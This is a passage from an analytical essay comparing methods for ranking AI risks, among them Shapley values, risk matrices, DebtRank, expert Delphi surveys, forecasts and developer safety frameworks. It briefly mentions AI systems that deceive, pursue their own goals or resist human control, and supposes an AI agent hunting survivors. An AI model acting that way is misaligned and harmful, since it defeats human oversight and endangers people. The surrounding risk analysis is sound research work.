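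*Shapley values* (Sempere 2019) lists the properties that uniquely determine the Shapley value: the shares always add up to the total, equivalent causes get equal shares, the order of arrival doesn't matter, and a cause that never makes a difference gets nothing. It also gives cases in which counterfactual shares add up to less than the total. Suppose ten people each release a copy of a dangerous AI model, and the first release does all the damage. The damage would still have happened if any one of them had not released a copy, so their counterfactual shares are all zero, while the Shapley value gives each a tenth. The same problem arises when either of two software flaws could have brought down a hospital by itself.

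Sempere shows that the shares the Shapley value assigns change when the same agents are grouped differently. This weakness matters a good deal for cascades. In his example, a charity's reminders raise a state's vaccination rate, and the charity's share is 250,000 people. When he splits the state government into ten agencies that are all necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000, although nobody has done anything differently.

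The same thing happens in the hospital example. Suppose the cyberattack does harm only if an intruder gets in and the backups also fail, and an analyst lists these as two causes. The flu's share then falls from 5,000 to 3,667, and the two parts of the cyberattack together get 6,333. Describing a cascade in more steps therefore increases its share of the blame. An analyst who splits cascades into many steps but treats a pandemic as a single event will find that cascades matter more, partly because of how the causes were listed.

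The calculation also needs an estimate for every combination of causes. Twenty causes have more than a million combinations, and people have observed almost none of them.

The better rule depends on the purpose. If the flu is coming whatever anyone does, stopping the cyberattack saves 9,000 lives, and a hospital that based its budget on saving 5,000 would be making a mistake. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing a known total into shares that add up to it, such as the percentage of the harm that cascades account for.

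Expected harm also depends on how often the two causes coincide. If each has a 1% chance of happening in a given period and they are independent, both happen in one period out of 10,000 on average. The expected toll is then 20.8 deaths per period, compared with 20 if the interaction is ignored. If they only ever happen together, it is 100. So a large interaction may add very little to expected harm unless something makes the causes coincide, such as a shared weakness or an attacker who waits for flu season.

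### Risk factors

Toby Ord proposes another way of counting, which gives slow and indirect harms a place beside direct ones. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, a podcast interview, he describes the usual list of existential risks as one way of slicing up the total. Asteroids get one slice, engineered pandemics another. One could instead pick any feature of the world, imagine pressing a button that removes it, and ask how far the total risk would fall:

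$$F = P(E) - P(E \text{ with the factor removed})$$

Here $E$ is an existential catastrophe. Ord's example is war between great powers. He thinks removing it would eliminate about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. Since he puts the total risk at 1 in 6, war adds about 1 in 60, or a bit more than one percentage point. That is far more than the risk from asteroids, although he counts only how much war increases the risk of other catastrophes. He guesses that climate change adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage point on the same measure.

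The button is important to the definition because comparing peaceful centuries with warlike ones wouldn't give the same answer. Peaceful centuries may also be richer or better governed.

Ord points out that the shares "don't have to add to one". If a catastrophe requires both a war and an engineered pathogen, removing either one prevents it, so each accounts for 100% of the risk. This is counterfactual credit again, applied to probabilities instead of deaths. So fragile infrastructure could account for 60% of the risk and engineered pathogens for 70%, but those figures would not determine which share is larger once the overlap is divided up.

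The method also applies to severity as well as probability. In the invented example, suppose that stronger hospitals and food reserves would cut the pandemic's secondary deaths from 30 million to 10 million. As a risk factor, weak services would then account for 100,000 expected deaths, ten times as many as the entire infrastructure failure. Counting only events that begin as cascades would miss nearly all of these deaths.

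Ord is skeptical of arguments from "double catastrophes", in which two rare disasters coincide. Two independent 1-in-100 events have a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening together. He considers a 1-in-20 chance of extreme climate change that would make some other risk ten times as likely. If that other risk were natural pandemics, which he puts at 1 in 10,000 per century, the added risk would be less than 1 in 20,000. A slight increase in a large risk adds far more. If ordinary tensions over climate change raised the risk from AI, which he puts at 1 in 10, by a tenth, they would add about a percentage point, more than 200 times as much. The same reasoning suggests that AI's smaller harms, such as widespread distrust or overstretched governments, could matter more by steadily raising the largest risks than by contributing to a rare combination of disasters. Ord calls his figures rough guesses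 and says he would welcome a more alarming case.

He also calls the idea dangerous, because almost any good cause can be presented as reducing a risk factor. Defining a factor broadly also inflates its estimated share of the risk. "Poor decisions by governments" is a factor in almost every catastrophe, so removing it would remove most of the risk, but mainly because the phrase covers so much.

### Risk matrices

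Many organizations rank dangers with a risk matrix, a table that gives a rating to each combination of probability band and severity band. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

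Scoring the invented events in a simple matrix produces both errors. Suppose a probability under 1% scores 1, a probability from 1% to 10% scores 2, and anything higher scores 3. For severity, up to 1,000 deaths scores 1, up to 10,000 scores 2, and more scores 3. The rating is the product of the two scores. The infrastructure failure gets 9 and the pandemic gets 3, although the pandemic's expected toll is 25 times as large. The 0.1% extinction event also gets 3, although its expected toll is 32 times the pandemic's.

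Cox warns most strongly about hazards whose frequency and severity are negatively correlated. For these, a risk matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. Direct catastrophes and ordinary cascades fit that description closely, since direct catastrophes are rare and enormous while ordinary cascades are common and mostly small.

Risk matrices also handle cascades poorly because each cell records only one severity. An attack on a software supplier might cost almost nothing 999 times out of 1,000 and billions the other time. One assessor might enter the typical result and another the worst, and Cox notes that different users can reach opposite ratings of the same risk. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing the ratings with numerical ranges and full probability distributions, which would at least include the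 rare attack that costs billions.

Much of the damage comes from crude bands and from multiplying the scores. If each step up a band means ten times the probability or ten times the deaths, the scores are logarithms, and one should add them:

$$\log_{10}(p \times h) = \log_{10} p + \log_{10} h$$

The pandemic then gets 5.4, the infrastructure failure 4.0 and the extinction event 6.9, which is the right order. The remaining error comes from the width of the bands, and it can still be too large to rank the two kinds of harm. An assessor who correctly places the extinction event between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 still doesn't know whether the direct or the secondary death toll is larger, because the probability at which the two are equal lies inside that band.

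### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries use *probabilistic risk assessment*. They trace the sequences of failures that could lead to a disaster, such as damage to a reactor's core, and estimate the probability of each step. They use event trees to work forward from an initial fault and fault trees to work backward from the disaster.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why standard probabilistic risk assessment fits AI badly. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but nobody can divide a neural network that way. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers did not anticipate. Tests can show that a system has an ability, but failing a test doesn't prove that the system lacks that ability.

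Their adaptation keeps the chains of steps. A simple one is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{ability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{ability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

Assessors place the result in one of nine likelihood bands, from more than 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion, and one of six severity bands. A standard table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. The bands are wide because a narrower estimate for an unprecedented event would be false precision. Assessors must also record their evidence and assumptions for each step, so that others can see where they disagree.

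The method lets assessors account explicitly for harm that spreads by applying *propagation operators*, Wisakanto and colleagues' term for standard descriptions of how a harm grows or changes as it moves through society. In one of their examples, a medical AI system makes slightly biased diagnoses. The errors accumulate, other hospitals adopt similar models, doctors adapt their habits to the software, and a whole group of patients ends up with worse care. This process is much closer to Kasirzadeh's accumulation than anything in an ordinary risk matrix is.

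But the method favors single large scenarios because it reports the highest risk level within each group of hazards. This keeps milder scenarios from diluting a severe one, which is sensible for a warning system. It loses information about expected harm, though, because many moderate scenarios can add up to more harm than a single severe one. If a direct catastrophe has an expected toll of 10,000 and 50 separate cascades have an expected toll of 1,000 each, ranking by the maximum puts the direct catastrophe first, even though the cascades' combined expected toll is five times as large.

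Assessments also cover one AI system at a time, so no one is clearly responsible for assessing harm that accumulates across hundreds of products from different companies, even if an assessor for one of them thinks of it. In long causal chains, errors multiply along with the probabilities. If the estimate for each of three steps could be ten times too high, the estimate for the whole chain could be 1,000 times too high.

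Wisakanto and colleagues accept that they trade depth for breadth, and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Their tool was an early test version in 2025. It organizes judgments about AI better than a plain matrix does, though its input numbers are still mostly judgments.

### DebtRank

Matrices and event trees start with a hazard. *DebtRank* starts with one member of a network, usually a bank, and measures how much damage its failure would do to the others. Battiston, Puliga and colleagues (2012), in *DebtRank*, define the impact of bank $i$ on bank $j$ as

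$$W_{ij} = \min\left(1, \frac{A_{ji}}{E_j}\right)$$

where $A_{ji}$ is the amount that $j$ would lose if $i$ failed, and $E_j$ is the capital that $j$ has to absorb losses. Every bank has a level of distress $h$ between 0 (healthy) and 1 (failed). A newly distressed bank passes on its distress, multiplied by $W$, to the banks exposed to it, and the process repeats until it dies out. DebtRank is the distress at the end minus the distress at the start, with each bank weighted by its share $v_j$ of the network's economic value:

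$$R = \sum_j h_j(\text{end})\,v_j - \sum_j h_j(\text{start})\,v_j$$

Suppose there are three banks of equal size, and the first fails, costing the second 40% of its capital. The third would lose half its capital if the second failed, so it loses half of 40%, or 20%. The DebtRank of the first bank is $(0.4 + 0.2)/3$, or 0.2. DebtRank counts the weakening of banks that stay open, whereas in a threshold model like Watts's the second bank would survive and pass no losses to the third.

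Battiston and colleagues applied this to 22 institutions that borrowed heavily from the US Federal Reserve during the financial crisis. Early in the crisis, an institution's failure would have affected an average of 8% of the network's value. At the peak, the average was 52%, and many institutions could each affect more than 70%, although each held less than 10% of the assets. A 10% shock to all of them at once would have led to total losses of 22% to 65%, depending on the date. The correlation between size and DebtRank was below 0.4, so size was a poor guide to which institutions were most dangerous.

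Loans between the banks were confidential, so the group used shareholdings as a stand-in and advises caution about the results. The original method also lets each bank pass on distress only once, which stops losses from circulating forever. A 2015 paper by Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues, also called *DebtRank*, generalized the method to keep it from underestimating losses on certain networks.

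In the expected-harm formula, DebtRank measures $C$. It gives the damage if a bank fails, but not the probability of failure ($p$) or, as *Quantification of systemic risk from overlapping portfolios in the financial system* (2018) notes, the loss from the failure itself ($D$). *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) gives a version that does include the initial loss, so comparing two DebtRank figures requires knowing which formula each one uses.

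Because the original DebtRank formula leaves out the initial loss, it can miss common-cause failures. If a faulty AI model disabled every bank at once, all the distress would be present at the start and none would spread, so the formula would give a score of zero for the worst possible outcome. A high score indicates contagion, but a system with a low score may still be unsafe.

DebtRank could in principle work for AI, with hospitals and power companies in place of banks and dependence on a model or cloud provider in place of loans. Earlier work has already mapped larger networks. *The multi-layer network nature of systemic risk* (2015) calculates DebtRank for several kinds of financial exposure, separately and combined, and *Identifying Systemically Important Companies by Using the Credit Network* extends the search for critical institutions from banks to companies across a country. But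 $W$ is missing for AI. A bank's balance sheet shows what it would lose if a borrower failed, but a hospital has no record of what it would lose without its AI supplier.

### Input-output models

Economists estimate how losses spread between industries with *input-output models*, such as the one Hallegatte adapted for Hurricane Katrina. If $f$ is the list of lost sales to final customers, and $M$ is a table of how much each industry buys from the others per dollar of its own output, the total lost output is

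$$x = f + Mf + M^2 f + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} f$$

The first term is the direct loss, the second is the loss to suppliers, the third is the loss to their suppliers, and so on. This sum has the same form as the one in the branching model, with industries in place of failures.

An amplification factor calculated from turnover can exceed 1 purely because of double counting. Suppose a cyberattack costs a carmaker $100 million in sales. It would have spent $50 million of that on parts, and the parts makers would have spent $10 million on steel. Adding up all the lost sales gives $160 million, a factor of 1.6. But the price of a car already includes the parts, and the price of the parts includes the steel. If each dollar is counted only once, the carmaker loses $50 million of income, the parts makers $40 million and the steelmaker $10 million. The total is $100 million, so the factor is 1.

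The basic model instead understates the harm when a cheap input is essential. A blood test costs little compared with an operation, so losing it looks minor in a table of purchases, but surgeons may have to cancel the operation without it. Hallegatte's version, which includes limits on production, handles such cases better. All these models rely on a table of purchases from normal times, which becomes less reliable as a disaster grows. They also measure money, not deaths or lost freedoms.

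### Measures of the tail

Banks and insurers often focus on the worst outcomes rather than the average. *Value at risk* at the 99% level is the loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded. *Expected shortfall*, which Nagaraj and Lee applied to fleets of AI agents, is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases.

If at most one of the three events in the invented example can happen, the pandemic and the 0.1% extinction event have a combined probability of 0.6%. Both therefore fall within the worst 1% of outcomes, and the value at risk is 50,000 deaths, the toll of the infrastructure failure. Value at risk is nearly useless for comparing catastrophes, because it would still be 50,000 if the pandemic killed a hundred times as many people.

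Expected shortfall does respond to the size of the catastrophe. It is about 25 million deaths without the extinction event and 825 million with it. But it falls to 31 million if the event's probability is 1 in 134,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, so it depends heavily on that estimate, as the expected total does. It also leaves out most of the infrastructure failure, because it counts only the worst 1% of outcomes and the failure is far more likely than that. Using this measure is therefore a decision to give frequent, moderate cascades little weight.

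### Ranking without known probabilities

When probabilities are unknown, one option is to rank risks by their worst case alone. This always puts extinction first, however unlikely it is, and cannot rank two routes to extinction against each other. Another option is to treat every scenario on a list as equally likely. The ranking then depends on how the scenarios are divided, since splitting "pandemic" into "accidental" and "deliberate" doubles its weight.

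Ranges of probability work better. If the pandemic's probability is between 0.1% and 1%, its expected toll is 50,000 to 500,000. If the infrastructure failure's probability is between 5% and 50%, its expected toll is 2,500 to 25,000. These tolls don't overlap, so the pandemic ranks higher wherever the true probabilities lie within their ranges. If the extinction event's probability could be anything from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, its expected toll is between 8,000 and 80 million. That overlaps with both of the others, so the extinction event should be left unranked.

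A break-even probability can sometimes rank the two harms even when the chance of extinction is unknown. In this example it is 1 in 134,000, and people only have to decide whether they are confident that the true chance is higher or lower. Someone who is sure that the chance exceeds 1 in 10,000 can therefore rank the two, provided that no cascade could also end in extinction.

The same test applies to cascades. Suppose AI contributes to 1,000 modest failures over the ten years, and each has some small chance of growing into a disaster that kills 50 million people. The cascades would match the pandemic's expected toll of 250,000 deaths if that chance were 1 in 200,000. A record of 1,000 modest failures with no such disaster would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a chance above about 1 in 330. Ruling out 1 in 200,000 would take about 600,000 independent failures with no such disaster. So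 the expected toll from cascades also depends on a probability far too small to measure, and in practice people use expert judgment to estimate both probabilities.

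## What do expert surveys and official assessments rank highest?

In recent surveys, AI experts rank dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks near the top, alongside competition between developers and the concentration of power. Financial regulators worry most about cyberattacks that could disrupt many firms at once. None of these assessments separates direct from cascading harm. Their probability estimates also differ enormously, partly because they define catastrophe differently.

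### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI over the five years to September 2030. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers in between. After the first round in September 2025, participants saw charts of everyone's ratings and the reasons behind them, and could revise their own ratings in October and November. All three rounds were completed by 214 of the experts.

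For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (level 1) to catastrophic (level 5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains how the researchers turned these points into a mean severity:

$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,q_k$$

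Here $q_k$ is the probability of level $k$. These are the five risks with the highest mean severity, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
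| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | between 5% and 10% |

"Business as usual" assumes that governments and organizations add no new protections against AI risks, while the last column assumes they make practical, cost-effective efforts. "Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception or hacking that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or malfunction. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads companies or states to release unsafe systems, and "false information" means false claims that AI systems spread inadvertently.

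Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm at 12%, and inequality and unemployment at 11%. The figure for AI pursuing its own goals fell by 8 percentage points to 9%, and no risk fell below 5%.

Three of the five risks that stayed above 10% (power centralization, inequality and environmental harm) mostly build up slowly. One participant called power centralization "stubbornly persistent" because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that competition would defeat attempts to reverse a gradual loss of influence. But only 34 participants claimed expertise in environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues also described the mitigations in a single sentence, so participants may have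 imagined quite different policies.

The drops in estimated probability are also hard to interpret. The estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by 10 points, perhaps because experts think competition is easy to manage, or because they think mitigation is already under way. A risk that starts with a high probability also has more room to fall. The study cannot distinguish these explanations.

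### What the ratings can and cannot rank

The five mean severities differ by only 0.05 points, too little to support a ranking. The chances of catastrophe differ more. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same mean severity, but the experts gave dangerous capabilities a chance of catastrophe 4.9 percentage points higher and gave competitive dynamics a higher chance of intermediate harm. If every catastrophe killed exactly a million people, the gap in the chance of catastrophe alone would amount to 49,000 expected deaths.

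Mean scores on this scale can hide much larger differences in expected deaths, because each level adds one point however many more people die. Suppose one risk is certain to kill 10,000 people (level 4), and another has an equal chance of killing 50 people (level 3) or 10 million (level 5). Both have a mean severity of 4, but the second has an expected death toll of about 5 million, 500 times as high. Level 5 also has no upper limit, so an event that kills a million people gets the same score as human extinction.

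The $100 billion threshold makes "catastrophe" broader still. MIT FutureTech told participants to rate a risk that could cause several kinds of harm by the most severe kind, so a financial crisis that killed nobody could count as a catastrophe. Hurricane Katrina, which did $107 billion in direct damage by Hallegatte's estimate, could count too. At $10 million per life, $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the one-million-death threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

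The question doesn't require a single event either. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Five years at that rate would come to about $105 billion. AI is responsible for only part of these losses, but an expert who added up ordinary fraud could reach the catastrophic level without imagining any disaster.

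Several of the 24 risks cause or overlap with others. Competition does harm mainly by leading developers to release unsafe systems, which makes it a risk factor in the sense used here. An AI-designed pathogen belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Participants handled this overlap differently. One rated the lack of transparency in AI systems low because other entries already covered its consequences, while another blamed it for deaths in healthcare and aviation.

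The researchers did not ask the experts how likely it was that at least one of the catastrophes would happen. For the top five under business as usual, the probability could be as low as 21.5%, if the other four happened only when dangerous capabilities also caused a catastrophe, or as high as 89.9%, if no two ever happened together. It would be 63% if the five were independent. The researchers warn against combining the figures at all, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

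Differences in severity ratings between risks may also reflect who rated them, because participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, and people who specialize in a danger may be unusually worried about it. When all the experts could choose any three of the 24 risks as their main concerns, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% power centralization, and 22.1% disinformation and influence. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this list but only 20th by severity.

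The biggest obstacle to comparing direct and cascading harm is how the risks are categorized. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes both the release of a pathogen and an attack that stops a blood laboratory. Of the risk definitions in MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, only the one for "multi-agent risks" includes cascading failures. Multi-agent risks are not among the top five by severity, but one participant described them as a catalyst for other risks, so their effects may be counted in other categories.

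*Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, also ranked interactions between AI agents highly. But six of its ten most promising approaches were about better tests for dangerous capabilities.

### Forecasts of larger catastrophes

The Forecasting Research Institute has a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031.

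Multiplying the experts' 62% by a quarter gives a rough probability of 16% by 2031. Experts in the Delphi study gave a higher probability, 21.5%, to a catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone, even though the monetary threshold was the same and the threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high.

This is partly because the Delphi study also counted accumulated losses and harm to things such as democracy and privacy. Another reason is that it reported means while the institute reported medians, and a few very high answers can pull a mean far above a median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

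Results also depend on who answers. Before a Harvard event on existential risk from AI, attendees answered a very similar question, and their median was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. They had chosen to attend, and the event took place more than two years after the survey. Some participants in the Delphi study had volunteered through a public form, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than other experts.

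The institute's panel also estimated the chance of a much larger AI-related catastrophe, one that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI develops:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

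The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI if the technology progresses rapidly, and about 30% if it progresses slowly. Both optimists and pessimists argued that fast progress leaves less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity.

These rare events make up nearly all the expected harm implied by the panel's forecasts. Even with slow progress, a 1% chance by 2050 of at least 800 million deaths means at least 8 million expected deaths. A 62% chance of one event that does $100 billion of damage is equivalent to 6,200 expected deaths, if each life is valued at $10 million. There could be several such events, and some could do much more than $100 billion of damage, but their expected harm would have to be about 1,300 times larger to match that of the rare events.

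However, the forecasts don't show how much of this harm is direct. The panel expected critical infrastructure errors and cyberattacks to be the most common causes of the smaller events, ahead of military systems, transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Those failures could easily spread. The question about larger catastrophes counts deaths over five years, which could include people who starved after a pandemic or a collapse of the power supply. It leaves out any loss of human influence that kills nobody.

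The panel addressed one slower harm, the spread of authoritarian government. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the world's ten largest economies, besides China and Russia, will be authoritarian by 2040. This gives some support to worries about concentrated power, but authoritarian governments can fall, and the forecast doesn't cover whether these would be permanent.

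On biological weapons, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, which compounds to about 1.5% over five years. If language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, the estimate rose to 1.5% a year, or about 7.3% over five years. It fell to 0.4% a year if developers also added safeguards and governments required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

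The median participant thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but a follow-up test found that it already had. Forecasters made similar mistakes in the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described in a post by Rose Hadshar and the institute. The subject experts among its 169 forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%, while the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. But the superforecasters had given an average chance of only 9.7% to the progress AI models made on four benchmarks by 2025, according to You On AI Field Guide's *The 9.7 Percent*. The subject experts did better, at 24.6%.

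Saeri and colleagues also compare their results with past tournaments, in which forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. Those tournaments used a threshold of 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study used one million, so the figures don't directly contradict each other. Forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities may also have underestimated its dangers, but they could equally have underestimated how well it would help defenders.

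### Official assessments

The World Economic Forum surveyed more than 900 experts for its *Global Risks Report 2026*. The World Academy of Art and Science lists the report's top five risks as geoeconomic confrontation (the use of trade and finance as weapons), misinformation and disinformation, societal polarization, extreme weather, and armed conflict between states. Harmful effects of AI ranked 30th on the Forum's two-year list but fifth on its ten-year list.

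AI can contribute to several of the higher-ranked risks, particularly misinformation, so AI's own position in the ranking understates its role. Polarization and misinformation are also risk factors that weaken a society's response to other disasters. But the Forum's ranking gives no probability of catastrophe, so it cannot be used on its own to calculate expected harm.

The UK government assesses sudden and slow harms separately. Its National Risk Register scores acute risks, meaning events that might need an emergency response, by likelihood and impact. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in 2025, covers pressures that wear down the economy or society over many years, including some from AI. This avoids having to describe a slow decline as a sudden event, but the register's scores cannot show whether the chronic risks are larger than the acute ones.

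Acute risks can still lead to cascades. In one of the register's worst-case scenarios, described in The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, a cyberattack overwrites data central to the financial system, which could take years to restore. Customers who no longer trusted their account balances might withdraw their money, which could threaten banks the attack did not hit.

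The Financial Stability Board warned of similar dangers in August 2026. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, wrote in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026) that the most advanced AI models could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence across the financial system. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes him as adding that the danger was especially great because so many firms depend on a few outside suppliers.

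Bailey asked firms and their suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", which is a common-cause failure. He also wanted them to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning machines with no software left on them. His previous two letters focused on other subjects, including the Middle East conflict and private credit, according to Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*.

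He described a second danger that could arise without any AI system failing. Investors have borrowed more to buy shares, and optimism about AI has helped push prices up. The Financial Stability Board (2026) warned that this borrowing could amplify losses if prices fell. In the dot-com crash, most investors had not borrowed to buy shares, which helped limit the wider damage.

The letter is good evidence that senior regulators take shared failures seriously, but weak evidence that such failures are the largest risk from AI. The Board's job is to protect the financial system, so it has little reason to compare a banking crisis with a pandemic. The Record also notes that nobody had yet seen widespread attacks using the many software flaws that companies had recently disclosed and patched.

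### What AI developers track

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions each one would trigger. These lists are much shorter than the Delphi study's:

- OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself.
- Google DeepMind's September 2025 version covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI that speeds up AI research, and AI that might resist human control.
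- Anthropic has thresholds for AI that automates AI research as well as for chemical and biological weapons.

These lists resemble the four risks in the EU's code of practice and lean towards direct catastrophes. None has a threshold for unemployment, concentrated power, or the number of hospitals that depend on one model.

The absence of these risks is weak evidence that the companies consider them small. A developer can test whether a model helps with a weapon and delay its release if it does, but it cannot measure unemployment or the concentration of power by testing one model. Withholding that model might also change little if competitors released theirs. Even the cyber thresholds cover how well a model can break into systems, but not how many other services would fail if it succeeded.

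## Does the ranking decide where effort should go?

The best place to spend the next dollar is where it would prevent the most harm. That is not always the largest risk, because some smaller risks are much easier to reduce. Measures such as faster security patches help against both direct catastrophes and cascades, so a government can justify them without ranking the two. But in a few decisions, above all how widely to distribute the most capable AI models, reducing one kind of risk increases the other.

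### Harm avoided per dollar

The quantity to compare is the fall in expected harm divided by what it costs:

$$\text{benefit per dollar} = \frac{E[H]_{\text{before}} - E[H]_{\text{after}}}{\text{cost}}$$

In the earlier invented example, the pandemic has an expected toll of 250,000 deaths over ten years and the infrastructure failure has one of 10,000. If $100 million of disease surveillance cut the pandemic's toll by 0.2%, it would save an expected 500 lives. If $100 million of backup generators cut the infrastructure failure's toll by 10%, it would save an expected 1,000, even though the pandemic is 25 times as large a risk.

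The size of a risk still matters, because a smaller percentage reduction in a larger risk can save as many lives. Surveillance would match the generators if it reduced the pandemic's toll by 0.4%. A reduction of 0.0125% would be enough for a 0.1% chance of an event that kills all 8 billion people. Anyone who thinks extinction is that likely will therefore usually favor work to prevent it, unless the work achieves almost nothing. However, nobody could distinguish a 0.0125% reduction from no reduction.

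Returns also diminish. The first $100 million of generators would go to hospitals with no backup power, and the next to hospitals that already have some. If the second $100 million saved only 400 lives, surveillance would become the better buy. A large budget should therefore usually cover several risks, whichever one ranks first.

### Three layers of defense

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, apply similar reasoning to the stages of a single risk. In their model, people can die out only if three layers of defense all fail. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps enough people alive to recover from a global catastrophe. The probability of extinction is

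$$p = c \times g \times e$$

Here $c$ is the probability that the danger gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, $g$ is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, and $e$ is the probability that a global catastrophe causes extinction.

Halving $c$, $g$ or $e$ halves $p$. Suppose $c$ is 10%, $g$ is 50% and $e$ is 2%, so that $p$ is 0.1%. Taking five percentage points off $c$ halves the chance of extinction, but taking five points off $g$ reduces it by only a tenth. Planners should therefore compare proportional changes and look for the probability they can halve with the least effort.

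A probability close to 100% is usually hard to halve. A large asteroid would affect the whole planet at once, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend the money mainly on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies, and little on trying to stop the damage from spreading.

The same reasoning leads to different priorities for different AI risks. An AI agent that wanted everyone dead could look for survivors and anticipate their plans, which would raise $e$. If it also acted too fast for anyone to respond, $g$ would be high as well, and most of the useful work would be prevention. A harm that grows in many small steps gives people more chances to intervene, so response deserves more of the money. Early detection helps most when the growth is exponential. The response also has to keep working during the cascade, so people need instructions for a power cut that they can read without a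 computer.

The halving rule makes the layers equally important only if extinction is the sole concern, since a catastrophe can kill many people without causing extinction. For example, it might kill 1 million people if the response contains it, 1 billion if it becomes global, and all 8 billion if resilience fails too.

| Change | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 57 million |
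| Halve $c$ (prevention) | 0.05% | 29 million |
| Halve $g$ (response) | 0.05% | 29 million |
| Halve $e$ (resilience) | 0.05% | 54 million |

Halving $e$ saves about an eighth as many expected lives as halving $c$ or $g$, because it doesn't save the billion people the global catastrophe has already killed. Counting Bostrom's $10^{16}$ future lives would make the three changes almost equally valuable, so even the choice between layers depends partly on the ethical question of whether to count future lives.

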